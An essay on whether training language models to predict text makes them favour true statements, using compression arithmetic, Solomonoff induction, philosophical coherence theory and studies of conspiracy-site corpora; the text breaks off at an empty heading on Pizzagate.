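# Coherent falsehoods and the claim that text prediction favors the truth

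## The claim that prediction favors truthful sources, and the objection to it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn most of what they can do by predicting text. Developers train a model on a large collection of documents, adjusting it until it predicts well how each one continues. Nobody labels the documents true or false, but the finished models still answer many factual questions correctly, and some writers think the training explains why. They argue that true statements fit together and that text that fits together is easier to predict, so a model that learns to predict text will come to favor true statements and truthful sources. The obvious objection to this truth-favoring claim is that many false beliefs also fit together.

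### Predicting text and compressing it

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The training procedure then computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. It is 1 bit if that probability was 1/2, 3 bits if it was 1/8, and zero if it was 1. Training changes the model's internal numbers to reduce the average loss.

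Over a whole document the losses add up to something simple. The product of the next-token probabilities is the probability of the document, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum:

−log₂ P(document) = sum over all tokens of −log₂ P(token | the tokens before it)

This sum is also very nearly the number of bits it takes to store the document using arithmetic coding. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the method with the string "AIXI". The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1. The example model gives "A" a probability of 0.45, so the first letter narrows the interval to the stretch from 0 to 0.45. The letter "I" then has a probability of 0.6 and takes that share of the stretch, from 0.09 to 0.36. Each further letter narrows the interval again, and at the end the encoder writes down a binary number that identifies the final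 interval. A probable text leaves a wide interval, which takes few digits to identify. The code is at most 2 bits longer than the summed losses, according to *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026). Lowering the loss on a text therefore shortens its encoding.

If D is the distribution the text comes from and M is the distribution the model has learned, the expected loss on a document is H(D) + KL(D‖M). The entropy, H(D), measures how unpredictable the text is, and no model can reduce it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(D‖M), measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real ones. It is zero only for the best possible predictor, which reproduces the distribution of the text exactly, including the errors. Neither term measures whether the text is true. If prediction favors truth, it does so because of how people write, or because a model of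 limited size cannot store everything and has to compress what it learns.

### Base models, assistants and personas

A base model is a model that has learned only to predict text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from a base model at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The prompt was the opening of a story in which Linda wants a job reference from her ex-colleague David, and the model continued the story by having David write a lukewarm one. A base model will continue a horoscope just as readily as a physics lecture.

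Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. Developers train the model on dialogues between a user and an assistant, reinforce helpful and accurate responses, and discourage inaccurate or harmful ones. A base model given only a question may continue with more questions, as in a quiz, but after post-training it answers the question.

To continue many kinds of document, a model has to infer who is speaking. Marks and colleagues use "persona" for any character that a model can simulate. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) uses it more broadly, for a cluster of speakers who share a style and a set of beliefs, which is the sense used here. The BBC and the *New York Times* belong to one such cluster because both write formal prose and hold that COVID vaccines are safe. A source cue is anything in the context that shows which kind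 of speaker is talking, such as a byline, a turn of phrase or an earlier claim.

A language model can give a false answer because it learned its training text badly or because it learned it well. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a set of test questions about things that people often get wrong, illustrates the difference with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. When asked for 1241 × 123, GPT-3 answered 14812 instead of 152,643 because it had failed to learn multiplication. When asked what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot, it answered that they may develop arthritis. This second answer is an imitative falsehood, a false answer that a model gives because that answer is likely in the training text. More training on the same text should correct the first kind of mistake, but it won't correct imitative falsehoods.

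### The case that models lean toward truth

Kevin Kelly boldly states the claim that prediction favors the truth in *AIs Want to Be Honest* (2026). Kelly begins with science, where a new finding in biology must not contradict established physics, so wrong ideas find it harder to gain acceptance as accepted results accumulate. Language models have absorbed those results and much else. If every textbook, map and novel has London as the capital of England, the model gives that fact more weight and uses it to assess other facts. A false statement conflicts with too much of the rest. Kelly concludes that truth is an attractor for these systems, a state they tend to settle into.

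Two further points make the case stronger than Kelly's essay does. Marks and colleagues point out that a model cannot reliably continue a worked solution to 347 × 28 unless it has learned how multiplication works, because a single procedure covers endless correct solutions while careless slips follow none. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that in ordinary writing true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. A model that registers whether a page has been accurate so far can then predict the rest of it better. Together, these points make a serious argument. Most factual writing describes one world, so a model that captures that world predicts much of the writing efficiently. Keeping track of reliability lowers the loss further, and neither requires anyone to label statements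 as true or false.

A weakness of Kelly's own version is that it treats coherence and consensus as the same thing. "The gradient in this system is consensus," Kelly writes, but consensus depends on how many people repeat a statement, while coherence depends on how well it fits with others, and many people may repeat an error. *Truth and AI* (Hargadon, 2026) starts from much the same picture of training but concludes the opposite, that truth enters "only sideways", to the degree that true statements also happen to be common, stable and consistent. That is good enough on settled questions, but on contested ones the louder or better-funded side pulls the model toward its view, whether or not that view is right.

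Hargadon adds that a model does not track which sources have been honest, and so amplifies a prolific liar. This probably goes too far. If Ravfogel and colleagues are right, a model does track something like honesty, at least within a page. But this sensitivity to truth can make the model better at continuing a falsehood. In their example, a model that classifies a claim about a faked moon landing as false can raise the probability that the next claim will be that the Earth is flat.

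### Three versions of the claim

"Models favor the truth" can mean at least three things, and people who argue about it often slide from one to another.

In the *probability version*, a model gives a true statement more probability than its false rivals. The interesting form of this version compares statements that are otherwise equal. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, asks why the training objective alone would favor one of two answers that are equally frequent and have the same format. In the *representation version*, the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads, differ systematically between true and false statements. In the *assertion version*, the model gives true answers to questions.

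Astrology shows that two of the three versions can hold while the other fails. In the middle of a horoscope column, a model may give high probability to the sentence that Libras are friendly, while its activations may represent that sentence as false. If a user asks the same model in a plain factual tone whether birth dates shape character, it may answer no. In that case the representation and assertion versions hold, but the probability version fails inside the column. The probability version could also hold without the representation version. A model could give "Paris" a higher probability than other cities as the capital of France because the pairing is so common, without having any general representation of truth.

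Researchers have already drawn parts of this distinction. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns et al., 2022) tries to find what models know, as distinct from what they say. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper et al., 2023) describes two ways of using a model to judge a statement, asking it for a probability and examining its internal state, and the two can disagree. Kelly's evidence bears mostly on the assertion version. It includes Claude's descriptions of correct answers as more satisfying and more coherent. But Claude is an assistant that has gone through post-training, and its descriptions of its own workings are also generated text. Kelly also grants that the bias toward truth "took a lot of work by teams of engineers and philosophers", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that prediction produces it unaided.

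### Falsehoods that are easy to predict

The argument that prediction favors truth is strongest when errors are unpredictable, meaning that they follow no rule a model could learn from the context. Suppose half the documents in a collection answer a question correctly and the other half answer it incorrectly. If the wrong answers are spread evenly over 1,024 possibilities, a model that matches these frequencies has a loss of 1 bit on the right answer and 11 bits on any particular wrong one. If the incorrect documents all give the same answer instead, the loss on that answer is also 1 bit, so the frequencies favor neither answer.

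A coherent falsehood is a false claim, or a body of claims, that follows a stable pattern, so that part of it helps predict the rest. Krestnikov draws the natural inference that training would not filter out a coherent false system. At least five familiar kinds of writing fit the definition of a coherent falsehood, though each is predictable for a different reason.

Popular misconceptions are the simplest coherent falsehoods. The belief that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis, for example, needs no supporting theory and can be stated in one short sentence, which people repeat in nearly the same words. A model can learn it the same way it learns that London is the capital of England.

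Conspiracy theories are predictable because they trace many events to one hidden cause. Once a writer has claimed that the US government carried out the 9/11 attacks, a reader can guess how the writer will explain almost anything that follows, including contrary evidence. The writer will probably say that the official inquiry is a cover-up, that a missing recording was suppressed, and that a journalist who doubts the theory is in on it.

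A pseudoscience such as astrology is regular because its rules generate new statements. Someone born in early October is a Libra, and Libras are supposed to be friendly, so anyone who knows the rules can predict what an astrologer would say about a person no astrologer has discussed. Lin and colleagues count such statements as false because they are true only within a belief system. The rules are still as useful for prediction as any others, since a model that has learned them will do better on the next horoscope than one that has not.

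Fiction is consistent by design. It is also usually labeled as fiction, so source cues ought to help more with it than with other kinds of coherent falsehood. Isaac Asimov's robots obey the Three Laws of Robotics in story after story, and a model that has learned the laws predicts those stories better. This misleads no one until the model presents the laws as fact, as GPT-3 did when it was asked what rules all artificial intelligences currently follow and answered that they follow the Three Laws.

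An ideology lets a reader predict a speaker's views on one topic from that speaker's views on another, and political scientists have long defined it in nearly these terms. Coppock and Green (2022) recount that Philip Converse used the word "constraint" for how well an observer could predict a person's other attitudes from one already known. Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, gives the example of American Democrats, who tended to favor both a larger welfare state and an internationalist foreign policy. But Coppock and Green note that Converse found only weak correlations among the policy views of ordinary people, so the pattern is presumably stronger in manifestos and opinion columns than in casual talk.

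Ideologies also mix value judgments with factual claims. "Taxes are too high" is a value judgment and is not false in the sense used here, while "Crime has risen every year for a decade" is a factual claim and can be false. A model that reproduces a speaker's values has made no factual error. Only the factual part of an ideology can count as coherent falsehood, and writers often combine the two in one sentence.

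Kelly anticipates some of this, saying that a lot of shamanistic knowledge is consistent within its own framework but does not fit everything else, and that what counts is coherence at the broadest scale. That may describe science, where people work to remove contradictions, but next-token training includes no such step. An astrology column and an astronomy textbook reach the model as separate documents, each full of cues about its source, and a model can lower its loss on both by learning both. The contradiction between them adds to the loss only where the context leaves it unclear which kind of document this is. Similarly, a good predictor of internet text needs to be able to continue documents from both the US Centers for Disease Control and the conspiracy site InfoWars, two sources that Joshi and colleagues contrast.

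This objection narrows the claim that prediction favors the truth, but the narrower claim is still worth testing. It concerns what a model does when the cues are weak or missing, and whether, in a model of limited size, extending one accurate picture of the world takes less capacity than maintaining many separate ones.

### What would count as evidence

The probability version is best tested on a model whose training text contains a true answer and a false one equally often and in the same style. If the model still gives the true answer more than half of the probability, that is evidence for the claim. An even split is evidence against it, as is a preference for the true answer that disappears when the false answers follow a rule. In the scattered case above, a model that only copies frequencies gives the right answer 1,024 times the probability of any single wrong one, even though wrong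 answers receive half of the total. Krestnikov therefore adds up the probabilities of all the wrong answers before comparing. If most of the training text already states the truth, a model's preference for it is consistent with both Hargadon's view and Kelly's, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

The representation version requires an internal pattern that separates true statements from false ones across unrelated topics. The hard cases are statements on which popular belief is wrong. The pattern is tracking popularity if it classes "knuckle-cracking causes arthritis" as true, and style if it changes with the formality of the prose. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the features that group truthful speakers together might be superficial, and Ravfogel and colleagues describe the "truth" that models encode as consistency with the majority of examples in the training data. Even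 a perfect internal record of truth would not establish the other two versions, since a model could use it to imitate liars more accurately.

Evidence on the assertion version is the easiest to collect, but also the easiest to misread. If a base model answered correctly where many people err, with nothing in the prompt to suggest a careful speaker, that would support the idea that prediction leads to truthful answers. If imitative falsehoods became more common as models learned their text better, that would count against it. A truthful chatbot is much weaker evidence, because its developers rewarded accuracy directly. Tests also have to measure whether answers contain any information, because a model that replies "No comment" to every question is perfectly truthful under the definition that Lin and colleagues use.

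## What theory says about compression, agreement and truth

If true statements compress better than false ones, a simple calculation should show it. Statisticians compare rival explanations of the same data using minimum description length, which goes back to a 1978 paper by Jorma Rissanen. They add up the bits needed to state an explanation and the bits needed to state the data using it, and prefer the explanation with the smallest total.

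Krestnikov applies the method to a corpus, meaning a collection of training text, in which some answers come from a true system of rules, T₁, and the others from a false one, T₂:

L(corpus) = L(T₁) + L(T₂) + L(sources) + sum over all answers of L(answer | its source)

The first two terms are the lengths needed to write down the two rules. L(sources) is the length needed to record which system produced each answer. The final sum is the length needed to encode the answers, given that record. Both systems appear in the total because the text includes the false answers too.

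### What a half-false corpus costs

In a hypothetical example, 2,000 different questions each get one answer. Half of the answers are true and half are false, in random order. Each question has one true answer and 16 wrong ones, and a rule that gives an answer to every question takes 200 bits to write down.

Suppose first that the errors are random, so that a false answer is equally likely to be any of the 16 wrong strings. The errors follow no rule, so we store only the true rule, which takes 200 bits. Marking the 2,000 answers as true or false takes 1 bit each. The true answers need no more bits, because the rule gives them. Each of the 1,000 false answers needs another log₂ 16 = 4 bits to pick out one of the 16 wrong strings. The total is 200 + 2,000 + 4,000 = 6,200 bits.

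The false answers could instead all follow one wrong rule, such as Krestnikov's example from algebra, which expands a(b + c) as ab + c rather than ab + ac. If the wrong rule also takes 200 bits, the two rules together take 400. The marks still take 2,000 bits, but the answers need no further bits, so the total falls to 2,400. If every answer also carries a visible source cue, such as a byline, the marks become unnecessary and only the 400 bits for the rules remain.

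| Corpus | Rules | Sources | Answers | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 200 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 6,200 |
| One false rule | 400 | 2,000 | 0 | 2,400 |
| One false rule with a source cue | 400 | 0 | 0 | 400 |

All three corpora contain the same amount of falsehood and differ only in how regular it is and how easy it is to see where it comes from. A learner that treated the false answers as noise instead of storing the false rule would need 6,200 bits for the second corpus too, so learning the falsehood saves 3,800 bits. The false rule takes 200 bits to store and saves 4 bits per answer, so it offsets its own length after 50 answers. The true rule does so after 49, because without it each true answer is one string out of 17.

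A more complicated falsehood takes more bits to describe, but the description is counted only once. Lengthening the wrong rule from 200 to 600 bits raises the total for the uncued corpus from 2,400 to 2,800 bits, and the rule then needs 150 answers to save as many bits as it takes to describe. Complexity therefore counts against a false system that rarely appears in the text, but it hardly matters for astrology, which has filled newspaper columns for decades. Krestnikov had expected longer false rules to do worse against the truth, but experiments did not confirm this. Krestnikov now treats the formula as a motivation for the work, not as a measured mechanism.

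Source cues in real text are usually imperfect. If a cue identifies the source 90% of the time, recording the source still takes about 0.47 bits per answer, for a total of roughly 1,340 bits. But people also write whole documents, which helps the predictor much more. If the 2,000 answers come in 100 documents of 20 answers, each by a single source, recording the source once per document takes 100 bits instead of 2,000, for a total of 500. In practice, the predictor uses the first answer to identify the rule and then applies that rule to the other 19, so a coherent falsehood can act as its own source cue.

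### Why the most likely answer is often true

When there are no cues, the best predictor copies the frequencies in the text, so the truth gets a probability of 0.5 in both cases. Each of the 16 random errors gets only 1/32, while the answer from the single false rule gets 0.5. (These probabilities reproduce the totals above. A string with probability 1/2 costs 1 bit and one with probability 1/32 costs 5, so the corpus with random errors costs 1,000 + 5,000 bits, plus 200 for the rule.)

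A program that always outputs the most likely answer would therefore get every question right after training on the random errors, even though half of its training text was false. After training on the single false rule, the true and false answers would be tied on every question. The program does better with random errors because they are split among many wrong answers, not because it filters for truth. If the errors are spread evenly over 16 wrong answers, the correct answer remains the most common until its share of the text drops below 1/17, or about 6%. With a single false rule, it stops being the most common as soon as its share drops to half.

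The program outputs whichever answer its supporters all word in the same way, whether or not it is true. Suppose we reverse the roles, so that the people who are right about knuckle-cracking word their answer in 16 different ways ("nothing happens", "it does no harm" and so on), while the people who are wrong all write "you get arthritis". The false answer now has probability 0.5 and each true one has 1/32, so the same program gives the false answer every time.

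On many questions, such as sums, dates and capital cities, that is the true answer. This is an advantage for the assertion version of the truth-favoring claim, because a user who asks for a date sees only the answer, not the probabilities behind it. The advantage disappears when the error has a standard wording, as popular misconceptions do.

### Solomonoff's predictor and the source of the text

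A more ambitious argument starts from an ideal predictor that Ray Solomonoff described in 1964. Sterkenburg (2026) observes in *Solomonoff induction* that researchers often refer to this predictor when trying to understand modern deep learning. It favors simple hypotheses and provably converges, which makes it attractive to those who argue that text prediction favors the truth.

In outline, the predictor starts with a list of all the probability rules that a computer could calculate, μ₁, μ₂ and so on. Each rule gets a starting weight wᵢ, with larger weights for rules that have shorter programs, and the weights add up to no more than 1. The predictor's probability for a text x is the weighted sum

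ξ(x) = w₁μ₁(x) + w₂μ₂(x) + …

After each new symbol, the predictor multiplies every rule's weight by the probability the rule gave that symbol, then rescales the weights, so rules that predict well gain weight. If one of the rules, μ, generates the text, the predictor's probabilities converge to those of μ with probability 1. Sterkenburg also gives a bound that holds for any text. Since ξ(x) is at least wᵢμᵢ(x), the predictor's total loss can exceed that of rule i by at most −log₂ wᵢ bits. If a rule starts with a weight of 2⁻⁴⁰⁰, the predictor's total loss never exceeds that rule's by more than 400 bits, however long the text becomes.

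These strong results rest on one assumption, that the sequence comes from some computable probability distribution. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), which has a similar list of bounds, describes this assumption as very weak. But the predictor converges to the process that generates the sequence. Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, calls the target the "true sequence generating posterior", where "true" refers to the probabilities with which the next symbol actually occurs. For a corpus of human writing, the generating process is people writing, including astrologers. If half of the writers answer a question wrongly, the generating distribution μ gives the right answer a probability of 0.5, and Solomonoff's predictor eventually does too.

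The preference for simplicity doesn't help either. The hypothesis that everyone always writes the truth may well have a shorter program, and so a larger starting weight, than the hypothesis that some people follow a false rule. But it gives any false answer a probability of zero, so its weight drops to zero when the first one appears.

A defender of the truth-favoring claim could reply that a predictor must capture the world people write about to predict their writing well. That seems right, and the shortest program that generates the world's text may well contain an accurate description of the world, which would support the representation version of the claim. But the program would also have to describe writers' errors accurately, and the convergence result applies to both descriptions together.

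The guarantee does not extend to real language models in any case. Sterkenburg retells an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any computable predictor of sequences of zeros and ones, a computer can generate a sequence that the predictor never learns, by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of no more than 50%. A predictor that learns every computable pattern therefore cannot be computable. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, finds that computable approximations have a problem too. Solomonoff's starting weights depend on an arbitrary choice of computing machine. With enough data, the ideal versions of the predictor come to agree despite this, but the computable approximations do not always do so.

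### Rival systems that fit together equally well

Some philosophers have held that truth is coherence, so a statement is true if it fits into the right system of statements. Others have made the weaker claim that coherence justifies belief, because statements that fit together are more likely to be true. The argument that text prediction favors the truth depends only on something like the weaker claim.

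The classic objection to both comes from Bertrand Russell. In *Truth and Falsehood*, a chapter of a 1912 book, he argued that several different sets of beliefs might each be coherent. A novelist with enough imagination might invent a past for the world that fits everything we know yet differs from the real past. In science, too, two or more hypotheses often account for all the known facts on a subject, and researchers do not always find a fact that rules out all but one. In *The Analysis of Mind*, Russell wrote that a consistent fairy tale, however elaborate, still differs from the truth.

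The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* rejects the reply that we should choose the most comprehensive system, because two rival systems could be equally large. It describes a better reply, which is that coherence theorists mean coherence with what people believe. "Jane Austen was hanged for murder" fits into some consistent set of statements, but nobody believes that set. This reply may protect the philosophical theory, but it doesn't protect a language model from coherent falsehoods, because people do believe conspiracy theories and astrology, and they have written those beliefs down at length in the text on which models train.

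Coherence may even favor fiction. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, remarks that a well-composed novel is usually not true and may still be far more coherent than reality. A novelist can cut whatever does not fit the plot, which a historian working from surviving documents cannot do. Coherence can therefore be a sign of truth only under further conditions, and much of the later debate has been about what those conditions are.

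### When agreement is evidence

The American philosopher C. I. Lewis proposed the most influential answer in 1946. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, he imagined several witnesses, none of them very reliable, who independently tell the same story. Each report alone may do little to confirm the story, but their agreement makes it highly probable, because each liar could have told many other false stories. Lewis compared the chance of a false agreement to the chance of repeatedly drawing the only white marble from a very large number of marbles.

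The same reasoning applies in court. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026) considers an eyewitness whose testimony would clear a defendant but is so unusual that it looks invented. If a second, independent eyewitness tells a similarly unusual story, the combined evidential value of the two testimonies can exceed the sum of their separate values, because two liars would be unlikely to make up the same odd story.

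Suppose two witnesses are each right 60% of the time, and that before we hear them we consider every possible answer equally likely. There are ten wrong answers, and errors spread evenly over them, so a witness gives each one 4% of the time. The chance that both give the true answer is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The chance that both give the same wrong answer is 10 × 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.016. If they agree, the probability that they are right is therefore 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.016), or about 0.96.

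Now suppose everyone who errs gives the same popular wrong answer. The chance that both witnesses are wrong in the same way rises to 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and the probability that an agreed answer is right falls to 0.36 / 0.52, or about 0.69. If the second witness merely copies the first, they always agree, so their agreement adds no information and the probability stays at 0.60, the same as with one witness.

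More witnesses help if they are independent and right more often than not. If ten independent witnesses are each right 60% of the time and all agree, they are right with probability 0.98, even when there is only one wrong answer to choose. But the effect reverses if most witnesses are wrong in the same way. When witnesses are right 40% of the time and there is one popular wrong answer, two who agree are right with probability 0.31, and ten who agree are right less than 2% of the time. If their errors were spread evenly over ten wrong answers instead, two who agree would be right with probability 0.82.

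Sources are often less independent than they seem. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* (2003), illustrate this with a murder. One source reports that the killer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and another that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. The story fits together, but that is weak evidence for it if the sources have conferred, or if all three saw only the jacket and two of them inferred the knife and the affair from it. Many coherent falsehoods arise in one of these ways. Astrologers agree that Libras are friendly because they learned the same rules, and a writer who already believes in a cover-up infers from that belief that a recording was suppressed.

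A language model in training does not correct for copying among its sources. If a thousand websites copy one false answer and ten people work out the true one independently, a careful reader would count the copies as one source. But a predictor that matches frequencies gives the false answer a probability of 99%, because it makes up 99% of the answers in the text.

### How much credibility witnesses need

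Lewis thought that agreement among reports could strengthen their credibility but not create it. Each report must be at least slightly credible on its own, which is why a novel's coherence is no evidence that its contents are true. Laurence BonJour, the best-known modern defender of coherence, disagreed in 1985, arguing that if witnesses are independent, enough agreement will eventually leave truth-telling as the only available explanation, even if all of them are known liars.

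In the standard probabilistic formulation of the dispute, Lewis was right. Let r be the probability that a witness reports a claim if it is true, divided by the probability that the witness reports it if it is false. One report multiplies the odds on the claim by r, and n independent reports multiply them by rⁿ. If one report leaves the odds unchanged, then r = 1, so any number of such independent reports also leaves them unchanged.

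BonJour's view remains appealing, and Roche, in *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*, uses a case with ten suspects to explain why. Suppose we have no idea whether the witnesses are liars or truth-tellers, so we consider the two equally likely. If they all name Smith, that surely counts against Smith. But these witnesses have some credibility, because they are right half the time, whereas someone who picked a suspect at random would be right only a tenth of the time. If two such witnesses agree, the probability that they have named the culprit is already 0.9. For a witness to have no credibility in this case, lying would have to be nine times as likely as telling the truth. Roche argues that a fair test of coherence should start from ignorance about the sources, and that the proof does not settle what happens under such ignorance.

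On most subjects, writers are right far more often than chance would predict, because they have looked at the world or learned from somebody who has. Text therefore usually meets Lewis's requirement easily, and when coherent text misleads, the more likely reason is that the writers were not independent or shared an error.

Even with independent and partly reliable sources, a more coherent story is not always a more probable one. Bovens and Hartmann consider n statements, each reported by a different source. Let aᵢ be the probability, before any reports come in, that exactly i of the statements are false, and let x be the chance that a source reports a statement if it is false divided by the chance that it does so if it is true. Reliable sources have an x close to 0, and sources that report at random have an x of 1. Once all the reports are in, the probability that the whole story is true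 is

a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₙxⁿ)

Two stories of three statements each both have a 10% chance of being entirely true before any reports. The statements in story A tend to be false together: there is a 75% chance that all three are false and a 15% chance that exactly one is. In story B, any two true statements guarantee the third, so there is no chance that exactly one is false, a 75% chance that exactly two are, and a 15% chance that all three are. After the reports, story B is more probable if the sources are good (0.93 against 0.86 at x = 0.1), but story A is more probable if they are poor (0.28 against 0.25 at x = 0.6). So whichever story we call more coherent, it is less likely to be true than the other at some level of source reliability.

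Bovens and Hartmann used pairs of stories like these to prove that no measure of coherence guarantees that a more coherent story is more likely to be true. Olsson reached the same conclusion in 2005 using two witnesses who give identical reports. For any measure that is not trivial in that situation, one can choose the witnesses' reliability so that the more coherent case is less probable.

These impossibility results rule out only a rule without exceptions, and the claim that text prediction favors the truth needs only a tendency. Olsson's Stanford Encyclopedia entry on justification mentions computer simulations by Staffan Angere in which, for almost all the established measures of coherence, higher coherence came with higher probability in most cases. Other philosophers reject the setup. Michael Huemer, who first published a proof against BonJour in 1997, later decided that it was mistaken,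 partly because it defines independence too strictly. *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence* (Poston 2021) re-examines the results with a model in which coherence depends on how well statements explain one another. But none of these replies removes the need for sources that do not simply copy each other, which is the condition that coherent falsehoods most often fail to meet.

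### What it costs to contradict everything else

The truth-favoring side has a better reply, which is that a false system must agree with other text as well as with itself. Russell's novelist must invent a past that agrees with every surviving census, map, diary and shipping record. That is much harder than writing a consistent novel, and it gets harder as the corpus grows. In a large corpus, it is plausible that a false system clashes with other text and that each clash takes extra bits to encode. The idealist philosophers whom Russell opposed held an extreme form of this view. As Russell summarized it, they believed that any set of statements short of the whole truth contradicts itself, which is too strong because a fairy tale need not contradict itself.

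Suppose people who believe the Earth is flat also write about their travels, and in 300 places they correctly report a flight time or sunset they observed that their theory gets wrong. A learner that generates all their writing from the flat-Earth rule has to store a correction for each of those places. At 5 bits each, the corrections take 1,500 bits in addition to the 200 bits for the rule, while the true rule needs no corrections.

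The learner should now store the false rule only if it is useful often enough. The rule still saves 4 bits for every false answer it yields. If the corpus contains 1,000 such answers, it saves 4,000 bits, which is more than the 1,700 bits it requires in total. If there are only 100, it saves just 400 bits, and the learner should treat the false answers as noise. In that case, the clashes have made the coherent falsehood much like random error, and the truth becomes the most likely single answer for the reason given earlier. This is probably the strongest theoretical argument that a model of limited size would favor the truth without any labels.

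The reply also explains which beliefs a model might fall back on when it has no cues. A flat-Earther and a geographer disagree about the shape of the planet, but they agree about what a passport is, how long a week lasts and which city is the capital of France. A model can use those shared facts to predict both people, and it needs the flat-Earth rule only to predict the flat-Earther on that one subject. Russell himself accepted that coherence is often a very important test of truth once we know some truths, and a corpus that is mostly accurate about everyday matters seems to meet that condition.

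But a learner can often avoid most of these extra bits by storing one boundary instead of 300 corrections: use the flat-Earth rule when these writers discuss the shape of the Earth, and the ordinary rules otherwise. If the boundary takes 50 bits, the false system takes 250 bits instead of 1,700, and it is worth learning even if it yields only 100 answers. BonJour would count this division as a defect, because he holds that a system of beliefs is less coherent if it splits into parts with few connections between them. Next-token training has no such penalty. Source cues make the boundary easy to apply, so contradiction adds the fewest bits when text clearly shows where it comes from.

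Some false beliefs contradict almost nothing else that people write. If knuckle-cracking caused arthritis, for example, very little of what people write about other subjects would have to change. The same is true of a false claim about a poorly documented event, because few records exist for it to contradict. A falsehood can also stay close to the truth, as a historical novel does when it adds one invented family to an otherwise accurate London.

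Conspiracy theories bear on many facts, but they come with a stock excuse for the ones that don't fit. Coherence theorists use a simple example to show how an excuse works. "Tweety is a bird" and "Tweety cannot fly" fit together badly until somebody adds that Tweety is a penguin. The addition makes the set more coherent, but it is also one more claim that could be false. An ordinary false theory needs a new excuse for each awkward fact, and each excuse takes more bits to encode. A conspiracy theory can explain away nearly all awkward facts with "They covered it up", so a model can learn that excuse once and reuse it whenever evidence contradicts the theory.

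## How coherent conspiracy theories and pseudoscience are as texts

The objection from coherent falsehoods assumes that real-world falsehoods fit together well enough for a model to predict them. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption on web pages, forum posts and survey answers, mostly about conspiracy theories. Their results seem to conflict, largely because "coherence" can mean three different things.

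Statements are logically consistent if they can all be true at once. A text is thematically connected if it keeps linking the same people, events and topics. Its wording is predictable if a model can give each next word a high probability. A telephone directory is consistent, but no model can predict the numbers in it. A page claiming both that British intelligence murdered Princess Diana and that she faked her own death is inconsistent, but anyone who knows such pages could have guessed either claim. A model's loss directly measures only how predictable the wording is, so consistency and connection affect the loss only when they help the model guess the words.

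### Conspiracy pages and mainstream pages

*LOCO*, short for "language of conspiracy", is a large collection of conspiracy texts. Miani, Hills and Bangerter (2021) built it by searching lists of conspiracy and mainstream websites for 47 keywords, such as "Pizzagate" and "flat earth". They gathered 23,937 pages from 58 conspiracy sites and 72,806 pages on the same subjects from 92 mainstream sites, about 88 million words in all. They labeled each page by its website, without reading it. When they classified 120 pages without knowing their source as a check, they correctly identified 85% of the conspiracy pages and 92% of the mainstream ones, so some pages from conspiracy sites probably contain no conspiracy theory.

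Miani, Hills and Bangerter (2022), in *Interconnectedness and (in)coherence as a signature of conspiracy worldviews*, used this corpus to measure how closely the pages' topics are connected. They built networks by linking keywords that appeared on the same page. Keywords had 0.97 standard deviations more links in the conspiracy network than in the non-conspiracy one. For example, a conspiracy page about COVID-19 is more likely to also mention 5G, George Soros and Bill Gates.

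Conspiracy pages were less coherent internally than mainstream pages, scoring 0.68 standard deviations lower on how closely neighboring paragraphs match in meaning. The researchers had first checked that documents made of randomly mixed paragraphs score lower on this measure than ordinary ones (0.36 against 0.48). When they compared the vocabulary of whole pages, however, leaving out pairs from the same website or the same keyword, conspiracy pages were more alike than mainstream pages, by 0.96 standard deviations. So conspiracy pages move from subject to subject but share many words about deception and suspicion.

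The shared vocabulary of conspiracy pages should help a language model that has read many of them, but their paragraphs are loosely related, which makes each one less useful for predicting the next. The study cannot show which effect is larger because it did not measure next-word probabilities. The shared vocabulary seems to be the stronger result, since type of website and page length together account for 42% of the variation in similarity between pages but only 8% of the variation in cohesion within them. Some of the similarity could also come from the corpus, because the conspiracy pages date only from 2004 to 2020, while the mainstream pages date from 1853 to 2020.

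More recent work also found a difference in vocabulary. In *Leave the world(view) behind, but keep the words*, Miani, Adornetti and colleagues (2026) had participants watch an ambiguous disaster film and write an essay on what it meant. Across two studies with 385 people, those more inclined to see conspiracies behind events wrote interpretations that ChatGPT rated no more conspiratorial than other people's, but they used more words associated with conspiracy theories, such as words about deception and government.

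The same researchers tested whether ChatGPT could recognize conspiracy texts by asking it to rate documents from 0 to 10 for conspiratorial language. Conspiracy documents averaged 6.93 and mainstream ones 1.58. Real conspiracy texts therefore contain cues about their source that a language model can detect. The cues are imperfect because mainstream articles that mention conspiracies also use more of this vocabulary. A model could mistake a debunking article for a conspiracy text, at least for a few sentences.

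### What held Pizzagate together

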